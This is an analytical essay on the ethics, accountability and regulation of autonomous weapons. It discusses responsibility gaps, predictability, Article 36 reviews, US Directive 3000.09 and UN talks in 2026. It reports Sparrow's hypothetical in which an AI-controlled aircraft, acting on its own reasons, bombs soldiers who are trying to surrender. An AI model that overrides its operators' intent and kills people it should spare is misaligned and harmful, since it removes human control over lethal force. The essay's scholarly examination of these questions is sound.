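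Bellaby's account of the limited machine is more useful, though he exaggerates when he says that its owners have no control. A commander who can't choose the target can still choose the area, the hours and the type of target. If she releases a learned system in a city, she takes a risk she could have declined. She is more like someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park than someone surprised by a stranger's crime. Her reason not to launch the system is stronger when she is less able to foresee what it will do.

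### Agents without minds

Another solution philosophers of technology have proposed is to apply the term "moral agent" to things without minds. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a concept of moral agency that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. Roughly, such an agent responds to its surroundings, changes its state without prompting and can change the rules by which it does so, and its actions can cause moral good or harm. Floridi later called the idea "mind-less morality" in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*. The idea is attractive because it lets people evaluate what a machine does, and repair it or switch it off, without first settling whether it has feelings.

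*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that this depends on how closely one looks. A program may seem to a user to act by itself, but its designer can see the table of instructions that controls it. If the program cannot modify that table, it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. By that test, a drone whose parameters stay fixed after training would not be a moral agent, even if its crew talked about what it "wanted". Brey (2014) suggests calling artefacts "moral factors" instead, because they can change what happens morally without being agents, as a speed bump outside a school does.

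Much of this disagreement is about words. Floridi and Sanders could call the drone at the bridge a moral agent if it adapted its own rules, but it still would not have used moral reasons to judge the corporal's death, and nobody could reproach it. The first premise would still not be satisfied. Their vocabulary could help an investigator who wants to say that a machine behaved badly even though no person did. Brey's vocabulary seems safer in an army, where someone will be tempted to report that the drone was the responsible agent.

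### Trained habits

The philosopher Don Howard accepts much of the codifiability argument but draws the opposite conclusion. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, he defends Arkin's basic idea that a machine need only do better than the average soldier. His example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015. He argues that a drone with Arkin's software and the hospital's coordinates would not have fired on it unless a person overrode the block. But he agrees with critics that nobody can write a rule for every battlefield contingency.

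Howard therefore wants to add machine learning inspired by virtue ethics, the tradition that puts good character before good rules. Parents correct and encourage a child in one situation after another until she responds well to new ones, rather than giving her a complete list of duties. Howard and a colleague have worked on training neural networks in a similar way, so that the networks develop habits of moral response. These habits would supplement Arkin's rules.

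Arkin objects that such a network is a black box. It couldn't reconstruct a justification for its choice, and its operator couldn't reliably predict what it would do. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are mostly rationalisations after the fact. He sees no reason to demand more of robots, and expects work on explainable AI to let them produce similar rationalisations. He also responds to the complaint that nobody agrees on which morality to teach, arguing that moral diversity among robots would be valuable, as it is among people. A Saudi health-care robot, for example, might rightly have different habits from a European one about touching patients. This disagreement is a smaller problem in war, because most states have accepted the main treaties.

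Habits would answer the codifiability argument if the training worked, because a network might learn to hesitate over the fifteen-year-old even though nobody had written a rule about him. But habits wouldn't meet the right-reasons objection. Virtue ethics comes from Aristotle, who held that a virtuous person must know what she is doing and choose it for its own sake. A child who shares her toys from habit may grow up to understand why she should, but Howard gives no reason to think that the network would.

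His remark about rationalisation is also less reassuring than he intends. A soldier's excuse may be invented, but his officers can question him, compare his story with other people's and sometimes change his mind. An investigation would be harder if a machine generated plausible explanations unrelated to what had caused it to fire. Diversity is also unlikely if an army copies one network into ten thousand drones, because none would refuse a bad order that the others accepted.

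### The decision that nobody can take back

Refusal is central to Leveringhaus's own argument, which he calls the Argument from Human Agency. Soldiers in many wars have held their fire, even under orders to shoot. They may have felt pity, or not wanted to kill a man who was doing nothing in particular. An autonomous weapon that nobody supervises will kill once it has selected a target, and no person can revise the decision.

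The argument doesn't depend on the corporal having a right to live. It could be better to spare him even if he has no claim against being shot. Combatants often die just because they are combatants, and mercy is valuable partly because nobody is entitled to it. At the bridge, the corporal loses the chance that somebody might let him go. The bored sentry's critics can therefore fault the sentry without claiming that the corporal was owed a judgement.

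Bomber pilots in the Kosovo war flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at given coordinates and never saw the people below, so they had little opportunity for mercy. Leveringhaus accepts that his argument also counts against this kind of warfare, though less strongly, because the pilot must still decide to press the button. Howard would add that distance alone doesn't prevent feelings such as mercy. The crews of remotely piloted drones may watch a man for hours and see his wife and children, which Howard thinks partly explains the crews' high reported rates of combat stress.

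Leveringhaus's argument matters for design because a working abort command preserves the chance to revise the decision to attack, as long as an operator is watching and has time to act. An ethical governor cannot provide that chance, since it holds fire only when a rule requires it. Programming a drone to spare one lawful target in twenty at random would not be mercy either.

Unlike someone who appeals to rights, Leveringhaus allows trade-offs. He accepts that using autonomous weapons could be justified, despite what is lost, if they saved enough lives, but he places a heavy burden of proof on their defenders. He is more worried about the weapons' present unpredictability, which he thinks makes it reckless to use them in most places.

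### Do the rules for people carry over to machines?

All these arguments apply principles about killing by humans to something that isn't human. The philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether those principles still hold for machines. On the usual view, violating a person's right means breaching a duty to him. A machine has no duties, so if it kills an innocent passer-by, it isn't clear that it has violated anyone's rights. But it also seems wrong to treat his death as bad luck, like a lightning strike, since people built the machine and sent it there. Programming it to behave *as if* it had duties would make it safer, but would not give it what Eggert calls moral receptiveness, which includes noticing that a situation is morally difficult, reasoning about it and wanting to get it right.

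Eggert also thinks that the principles for machines should be stricter than those for soldiers. A terrified soldier who shoots a child in the dark may deserve to be excused, at least in part. A machine is never terrified, so it can't have this excuse. This usefully corrects Arkin's standard of the average soldier, because the average includes killings that we excuse only because the soldier was afraid or exhausted. But it may not show that different principles apply, since shooting the child is wrong in both cases and the soldier merely has an excuse.

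Eggert's most original worry is that delegation might seem to make wrong acts permissible. One bomber attacks a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Another deliberately attacks the same number of civilians to spread terror. Many philosophers consider the second act worse because of what the pilot intends. If a machine has no intentions, that difference disappears, along with one reason for calling an attack wrong. An investigator who can't explain the machine's output may not be able to tell which kind of attack it was. Eggert suggests giving machines rules that depend on the victims, such as never killing civilians, since those rules don't require the killer to have a mind.

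The person who chose to send the machine still has intentions. If a general releases a weapon because she expects it to terrorise a town, leaving the details to software doesn't make the attack any better. The worry is more serious when nobody intended the result. If civilians die this way, a philosopher who judges killing only by the killer's reasons would have little to say about their deaths, though one who starts from the civilians' rights can still object. Eggert's problem should therefore concern critics as well as supporters, because the more the wrongness of killing depends on the killer's mind, the harder it is to explain what is wrong when the killer has no mind.

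### A ban, a human decision or a moral cost

In 2019 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called weapons that take lives without human involvement morally repugnant and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus points out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. To support a complete ban, the objection would have to identify a wrong that nothing can outweigh and no narrower rule could prevent. The contract argument comes closest, because under it every killing of a soldier by a machine violates his rights. But it would not cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. It also exempts crude weapons and leaves open whether the benefits could justify the breach. If the argument is correct, the natural conclusion is a ban on sophisticated autonomous weapons that target people, though exceptions would be open to debate.

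If someone has to judge each particular killing, there is a duty to keep a human decision. Approving a blurred shape on a screen would not be enough to meet it. The operator needs enough information to recognise why the corporal might be spared, time to think about it, and permission to refuse. Engineers could keep the governor as well, so that an attack needed her consent and also had to pass the governor's checks. But target-centred philosophers reject the premise that someone has to judge each killing, and that premise would also forbid a good deal of artillery fire.

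The most defensible conclusion is that there is a moral objection to killing by machine, but that it can be outweighed. Purves and colleagues say this of their right-reasons objection, Leveringhaus says something similar about human agency, and one can accept it without believing in the combatants' contract. It doesn't specify exactly how many lives would outweigh the objection. Suppose that an autonomous drone would probably kill four civilians in an operation and a remotely piloted one five. Because the difference is small and the estimates are rough, the objection to removing the human decision could reasonably justify using the pilot. But if jamming rules out remote piloting and the only alternative is an artillery barrage that would kill 40 civilians, it would be hard to justify the 36 additional deaths on the grounds that enemy soldiers deserve a human killer.

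## Can predictability stand in for accountability?

An army that uses a drone instead of an artillery barrage may kill four civilians instead of 40, but the victims' families will still ask who is accountable. Supporters of built-in constraints reply that the people behind a predictable weapon can be held accountable for what it does because they could foresee the harm. They are responding to an argument that began in 2004 with examples such as lifts and robot dogs.

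### A lift that keeps an executive waiting

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. A person has control if she knows the relevant facts, decides freely and has alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user, because it describes what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

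Machine learning upsets this arrangement because the machine's behaviour can change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Matthias thinks that nobody had enough control in these cases to deserve blame. He concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

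Matthias's medical example is closer to a weapon with known flaws. In places without an experienced pathologist, a program looks for lung cancer cells. Its makers have tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, so it sometimes reports cancer in healthy people. Although everyone knows this in advance, Matthias concludes that the programmer does not deserve blame for a false alarm. So even when people can foresee that errors will happen, it may be hard to find anyone to blame for a particular one.

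### Whom to try for a robot's war crime

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls it the classic statement of the argument. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine does this deliberately, for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it.

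The programmer has two defences. He may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that he could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming him to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when an officer's artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely inaccurate. But a truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and the commander's orders influence that choice without determining it. Punishing her for the weapon's choices therefore becomes less fair as its autonomy increases.

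That leaves the machine, which a court could lock up or destroy. But Sparrow thinks that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and in a way that would leave us feeling we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. If machines could suffer like that, we would have to mourn them like soldiers, and there would be little point in sending them to war in soldiers' place. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and rejects it. Even if the paper is right about future robots, no present weapon comes close to being an appropriate subject.

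Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for the deaths autonomous weapons cause, because otherwise we would be treating enemies like vermin, and because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He concludes that these weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thinks having a person approve each attack would help only for a while, because combat is getting faster and enemies will attack the radio link. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has labelled hostile is also relying on a machine to identify the target.

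### The reply from predictability

Both arguments depend heavily on the premise that people cannot foresee what the machine will choose, and this is the premise that built-in constraints attack. A drone with coded rules and fixed parameters doesn't revise its goals in flight. The reply can be set out in four steps:

1. People can fairly answer for harm if they could foresee it and could have prevented it.
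2. If testers can predict how a weapon behaves under given conditions, its designers, the officials who approve it and the commanders who launch it can foresee the harm it will do there.
3. The designers could have changed the weapon, the officials could have refused approval, and the commanders could have held it back.
4. So each of them can answer for their part in the harm.

In Matthias's terms, the weapon has an operating manual again. Supporters add that a digital weapon can keep records, whereas investigators of an infantry fight may have only the memories of frightened people. The weapon's log might contain the software version, the mission's boundaries, the drone's confidence in each target and the name of the officer who accepted the mission. Arkin's responsibility advisor would already have stored that name.

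Logs make orders easier to trace. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys its log unless it has already transmitted the data, and jamming may prevent that. An entry such as "armoured vehicle, 97%" also records how the network classified the target, but not why. The log is therefore most useful for finding out what people did before the launch.

Sparrow would not accept reliability as a substitute for accountability, judging by his argument about child soldiers. A child assassin might kill a particular person more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child might still do something else, and he is too young to be responsible for it. Sparrow thinks sophisticated machines will likewise be too autonomous for their commanders to be responsible for what they do, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves.

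In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny that child soldiers leave a responsibility gap. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the people those children killed. It is negligent to give dangerous tools to someone who isn't competent to use them, just as it is to let a learner drive alone. They are surely right about Kony, but his case is easier because he was wrong to arm the children at all. It is harder to say who is responsible for a death when it was reasonable to use the weapon.

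### Bridges, drugs and tractor drivers

Simpson and Müller treat a weapon like any other engineered product. Suppose engineers design a bridge for vehicles of up to 5 tons, and an official inspects it. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and the inspector probably is too. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call how reliable a product ought to be its "tolerance level".

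One failure often can't show whether a product is reliable enough. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, a single case doesn't show whether the drug meets that limit. Somebody has to count the cases among everyone who takes it. The company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates even though it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

For weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the stated limits of use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everybody did their duty, some civilians might still die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this provided that civilians are at less risk than they would be from an all-human army and the risk is as low as technology allows. They compare the weapon to a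 dam above a valley that floods. The dam may burst, but the villagers still gain if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

A low average risk can still be unfair to particular people. Simpson and Müller discuss an example of a policy that would cut expected deaths in a population of 20 million from 40 to 11, but would expose one million of those people to five times their original risk. They agree that this is objectionable, but argue that a good enough weapon would be different because it would not increase any civilian's risk.

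Predictability probably cannot stand in for accountability when a weapon makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose artillery fire gives each of a village's 1,000 inhabitants a 1 in 500 chance of dying, or two deaths on average. A drone would reduce the average to 1.5 deaths. But it tends to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, so the 50 people who drive tractors face a risk of 1 in 50, while the other 950 face 1 in 1,900. The drone is safer than artillery for the village as a whole, but ten times as dangerous for the tractor drivers. If testers have found this pattern, the officials who approve the drone know which people they are putting in danger. By Simpson and Müller's own standard, they should not use it there until engineers have fixed the problem.

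### An ambulance, a farmer and a bus

Specific cases make it easier to judge whether predictability can stand in for accountability. In three hypothetical incidents, the road drone, which searches for armoured vehicles at night, kills people it should have spared.

An enemy military ambulance with a large red cross uses the road every night at about one o'clock. The drone's infrared camera can't detect the painted cross, and the ambulance has the same chassis as a troop carrier. Engineers simulate the mission 200 times, and the drone attacks the ambulance in 188 of the runs. The colonel reads their report and launches the drone anyway, because he hopes to catch a convoy at the same hour. The drone attacks the ambulance and kills three medics.

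The army has certified that one in 1,000 of the drone's attacks hits a civilian by mistake. Forty commanders each launch it 50 times, always within its limits, and each launch leads to one attack. In one of these 2,000 attacks, the drone kills a farmer harvesting at night.

The drone is certified for dry weather, rain and fog, but a captain launches it in falling snow. It mistakes a bus with a white roof for a troop carrier, and six passengers die.

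| | The ambulance | The farmer | The bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could foresee it? | The engineers and the colonel | Officials could foresee roughly how many such deaths to expect, but not this one | Nobody could foresee the attack, but the captain could know that the drone was untested in snow |
| Who could prevent it? | The colonel, by waiting | Officials, by insisting on a better drone or fewer attacks | The captain, by not launching |
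| Who can explain it? | The colonel | Officials can explain the error rate | The captain can explain the launch, and engineers may later explain the mistake |
| Whom could a court punish? | The colonel, for a war crime | Probably nobody | The captain, probably for a lesser offence |
| Who could compensate? | The state | The state, though perhaps only voluntarily | The state, and possibly the manufacturer |

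### When the tests forecast the crime

The reply works best for the ambulance. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A forecast of 188 attacks in 200 runs should be enough, even if the colonel would much rather have hit the convoy. The better the testers understand the drone, the harder it is for him to blame it. (The drone was also highly predictable while it was killing the medics, which is a reminder that predictable behaviour can be terrible behaviour.)

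But the forecast has to reach someone who can stop the launch. If a staff officer had left the engineers' report in a folder, the colonel would have launched the drone without knowing about the ambulance, and the people who knew would have had no part in the launch. An army that wanted to protect its colonels from blame could keep such reports from them. A log of who opened the forecast, and when, would make that harder.

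Deaths are also harder to punish when the known risk was small. If the drone had attacked the ambulance in only 10 of the 200 runs, the colonel would have known there was a 5% risk of an attack, but not that one would happen. A national court might still convict him, because some national laws punish recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. But convicting him under the Rome Statute would be difficult.

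### One in a thousand

Before the first launch, officials can work out that 2,000 attacks will include two wrong ones on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. But each commander is responsible for only 50 of the attacks, so her chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. All 40 commanders can truthfully say they expected to kill no civilian by mistake, even though the ministry that sent them expected two wrong attacks.

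Nobody could have named the farmer or the night of his death in advance. Matthias notes this limit of statistics in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, this guarantees nothing about any one machine's errors, so it is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility. The final count of mistakes is also weak evidence of whether the drone has become less reliable since the army certified it. If it makes four wrong attacks, its reliability may have fallen, but even if the true rate were still one in 1,000, four or more would occur by chance about one time in seven.

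Probably nobody will go to prison for the farmer's death. A criminal court judges a particular attack, and to convict the commander of directing it at a civilian, the court would normally need proof that she meant to, or that she knew this attack would hit one. She knew only of a 1 in 1,000 risk, and she had no more reason to cancel this launch than the other 49. If the risk was justified, she wasn't reckless. The officials knew that some attack out of 2,000 would go wrong, but they didn't know it would be this one, and they didn't order it.

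It is debatable whether this amounts to a responsibility gap. Transport ministers can predict road deaths each year, but courts don't convict them of those deaths. Simpson and Müller would say that nobody did wrong if the drone was as reliable as it ought to have been. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. Supporters can say that the farmer is a rare exception among all the people the drone kills, while critics can count only the civilians it kills by mistake and say that nobody is to blame for any of those deaths. The critics' count seems closer to Sparrow's view, because he insists that someone must be responsible for civilian deaths in particular.

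But accountability involves more than punishment. The officials chose the error rate, so they can explain why they accepted one in 1,000 and what reaching one in 5,000 would have required. A minister could lose his job over the answer. When the error rate is known, accountability therefore moves up from the commander who launched the drone to the officials who approved it.

They still can't give the farmer's family a good reason for his death. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting the law of war, describes this difficulty in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report that followed a meeting with independent experts. The report distinguishes the causal explanation of an attack, that the target matched a technical description, from a reason that could justify it. The passage is about combatants, but it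 applies even more clearly to someone who should not have been a target.

### A launch in the snow

The captain could foresee that nobody knew how the drone would behave in snow. This is almost as important as foreseeing the attack on the bus, which nobody predicted and which therefore seems to defeat the reply from predictability. She resembles a driver who takes a 7-ton truck onto a 5-ton bridge. He can't predict when the bridge will give way, but that doesn't excuse him, because the weight limit was there to keep him off it.

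A war crimes conviction is unlikely, because she didn't know that the drone would hit civilians. A court martial could still convict her under her own country's law for disobeying orders or neglecting her duty. Such a charge is probably a fair description of what she did, though it may seem a small offence beside six deaths.

The captain is less to blame if the army told her only that the drone "fails once in 1,000 attacks". Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a swamp than in a forest, and most often in a sandy desert. Soldiers learn this about rifles in training. If nobody taught the captain how snow affects the drone, the people who trained her share the responsibility.

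If the snow began an hour after the launch, the designers should also have to explain why they didn't build in a constraint that disarms the warhead when the camera images differ too much from those in the tests. A few failures may be as rare as a flood that comes once in 300 years, but snow in January is not that rare. An enemy will also search for conditions in which the drone fails, so a ministry that pleads bad luck should have to show that it had searched for them first.

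### Commanders, states and manufacturers

Existing law already makes people and institutions answer for harm that somebody else caused, but none of it fits these incidents exactly.

Under command responsibility, a court can convict a military commander whose forces commit crimes if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?*, an online essay, says that this typically applies only if she ordered the crimes or knew about them and did nothing. The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who *should* have known. However, the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. Prosecutors would have to charge the captain in the snow with her own attack and prove what she herself intended or knew. In a footnote to its report, the ICRC also asks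 whether a person can be criminally accountable without the required knowledge or intent.

Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, considers changing the rule so that commanders are accountable for a robot's war crimes as they are for those of their unit. This would give them a strong incentive to use the weapon only where they were very confident in it. But he thinks it would arguably be unfair if the robot malfunctioned through no fault of theirs.

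State responsibility avoids this problem, because a state may owe compensation for its forces' violations of the law of war even if nobody is personally guilty. In principle, the state would clearly owe compensation for the ambulance. For the farmer, it can argue that it owes nothing, because an honest mistake breaks no rule if the army took all feasible precautions. His family will usually find it hard to sue a foreign state in their own courts, and may have to rely on their government to press the claim. Even when a state pays, the money comes from taxpayers. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but did not accept legal liability.

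Product liability allows injured people to claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product, often without proving carelessness. It might help the bus passengers' families if the manufacturer had known about the problem with snow and hidden it. It would do little for the farmer's family, because a drone that makes one mistake in 1,000 attacks, as promised, is not obviously defective. A published error rate may even protect the manufacturer, which can say that it warned the army. American law also gives a defence to contractors who follow government-approved specifications and warn the government of dangers they know about. American courts dismissed a claim by relatives of the airliner's victims against makers of the warship's air defence system.

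Such problems also arise with other weapons. Horowitz recalls that an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003 and that nobody was held personally accountable. He suggests borrowing from vicarious liability, under which an employer, for example, pays for harm that an employee causes at work. A government could go further and promise to compensate every civilian whom its autonomous weapons harm by mistake, whether or not anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller note that the law might reduce unjust deaths by requiring perfect reliability, even though they think morality requires less. Under the compensation scheme, the farmer's family would be paid, and the ministry would have a financial reason to improve the drone.

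### Accepting the blame in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a different solution in 2022. According to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a reply to their article, they would allow an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts moral responsibility in advance for any of its actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit", because the person goes ahead hoping that nothing terrible will happen. Taddeo and Blanchard also propose institutional safeguards.

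This would satisfy at least part of Sparrow's demand that someone should accept responsibility for an enemy's death or be capable of being held responsible for it. It is also fairer to the officer, because she knows the terms beforehand. But she has to be free to refuse, because an officer who would lose her post by refusing has not really accepted responsibility.

Luck also makes it hard to assign responsibility. All 40 commanders who used the drone took the same risk, and on average two wrong attacks will follow. The commanders are equally responsible for taking that risk, but if they are responsible for the deaths, one or two of them are responsible for something the others avoided only by chance. An officer who accepts responsibility can apologise to the farmer's family or resign, but her acceptance doesn't establish the intent that a criminal court looks for, so it can't make her guilty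 of a war crime.

Predictability makes the gamble more reasonable, because the person taking it knows the odds. With the certified drone, each commander accepts about a 5% chance that, over her 50 launches, she will have to answer for a wrong attack. The captain in the snow has no such figure, so if she signed a form taking responsibility for whatever happened, she wouldn't know how much risk she was accepting.

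### Condition or replacement?

The ICRC gives predictability a limited role. Its 2018 report describes predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human intent to the outcome of an attack. The connection weakens as people become less certain which target the weapon will hit, where and when. A weapon that circles for two days creates more uncertainty than one that flies for ten minutes. The connection effectively breaks if a weapon that selects targets keeps learning after it has been tested.

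But the ICRC doesn't think predictability settles the ethical questions. It holds that people remain responsible for using force and can't transfer that responsibility to a machine or a program. It adds that it isn't enough for people to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon. Their reasons for activating it in the particular circumstances must connect directly to the consequences of the attack, though the report doesn't specify how close that connection has to be.

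A land mine responds predictably to a footstep, but if it kills a child decades later, there may be nobody left to hold accountable. A soldier's behaviour is much harder to predict, but an army can accept some uncertainty about what he will do because a court can question and punish him. A drone can't be held responsible, so all the blame must fall on people, which is fair only if they had some idea of the risk they were taking.

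Predictability is therefore a condition of fairly blaming someone for a particular death. Some other kinds of accountability don't require it. The captain can answer for launching a weapon whose behaviour she couldn't predict, and a state can compensate the bus passengers' families for an attack that nobody foresaw. Predictability can't replace accountability either. Although the engineers' forecast about the ambulance was excellent, the colonel will stand trial only if somebody has both the authority and the will to prosecute him.

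## Who sets the constraints, and who can remove them?

The colonel's own government would usually decide whether to prosecute him. It also decides what limits his drone must have before he receives it, and it can remove them later. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so for now designers are bound by the general law of war, their country's policy and the customer's contract.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

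Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to buyers as well as makers, so an army that imports the road drone can't simply rely on the exporter's legal review.

The legal reviewers would read the drone's test results and ask where the army expects to use it. They might decide that it would be lawful on an empty road at night but indiscriminate in a village, and approve it on condition that the warhead can't arm outside the strip. That boundary is then part of the weapon they approved, so if a technician later deletes it, the army ought to send the drone back to them as a different weapon, even though it looks the same.

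Legal reviews matter to designers because they happen while the design can still change. A note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, listed by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase in which armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the machine. Requiring an abort command in the contract is much cheaper than adding one to 5,000 finished drones.

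The review depends on the state's honesty, because the state examines its own weapon and Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the result. Reviewers also concentrate on how an army would normally use the weapon. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the expert group's debate, Singapore's delegate described the test as the weapon's normal, intended or expected use in combat. A drone that is lawful with its boundary in place can therefore pass even if someone could remove the boundary in a minute. States outside the protocol, such as Turkey and the United States, review weapons under their own rules.

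### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. The captain of a warship may exercise enough judgment by deciding when to switch on a gun that shoots down missiles, but using a drone that looks for people in a town would presumably require much more human judgment.

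The directive is more specific about testing. Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon has to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators need a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm interference could cause.

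Most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval twice, once before formal development and again before they enter service. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against fast attacks. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. DARPA's ASIMOV programme may eventually give these officials better evidence, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for approval.

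The directive is therefore a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, although some people mistakenly describe it as an American ban. A defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress because it is not a statute. Legal scholars still treated it as current policy in 2026, but the Pentagon was also planning to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027. A command created to use such weapons will probably want quicker approvals.

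### What the expert group agreed in September

The UN expert group's text is less detailed than the directive, but many more countries helped write it. The draft report of 3 September 2026 stated that "control and human judgment" are needed to uphold the law of armed conflict. People could exercise this control "directly or indirectly", through measures before or during the weapon's use. Either way, they had to judge what measures the law required in the circumstances. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch listed measures for reducing risk throughout a weapon's life and others on responsibility and accountability when he presented the report.

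The phrase "control and human judgment" replaced "human judgment and control", which appeared in earlier drafts. Israel's delegate objected that readers might take the older phrase to mean that a person must control the weapon continuously while it operates. She said people could also exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Greece preferred the older phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

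Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a human to intervene usefully. This is a good objection for air defence, but it has less force for a drone that circles for an hour, since an operator with a working link has plenty of time to call it back.

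Both sides could use the ICRC's position. Its delegate said that the law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. So a boundary and a timer can count as control, provided someone has checked that they suit that attack. Israel's list includes system design, but a designer can't make that check years in advance.

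Delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC read "can" as requiring that users be able to impose the limits. Canada didn't regard the measures as obligations. An engineer deciding whether to install an abort command would get a different answer from each of them.

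Before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that it understood "must" in the text to reflect only each state's existing obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It also didn't read the text as ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. The states therefore reached consensus, but their agreement was limited. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the references to human control but accused Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening the text. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

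### Two more years

The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference president said some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

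Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press, which relied partly on Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single opponent could have blocked the proposal.

Other counts of support measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had explicitly backed moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument, which need not be a treaty. A year earlier, the General Assembly had asked only for the elements of an instrument to be completed "with a view to future negotiation".

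Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He added that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. But existing law leaves each state to decide whether its own weapon complies, and it contains no general ban on weapons that select people as targets. Countries that want such a ban need new rules, even if existing law already forbids every unlawful attack.

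States such as Britain and China stood between these groups, welcoming further work under the convention and stressing consensus. Austria had warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. The conference went slightly further by requiring the experts to produce an instrument, though it may turn out to be voluntary.

### Which rules could a design satisfy?

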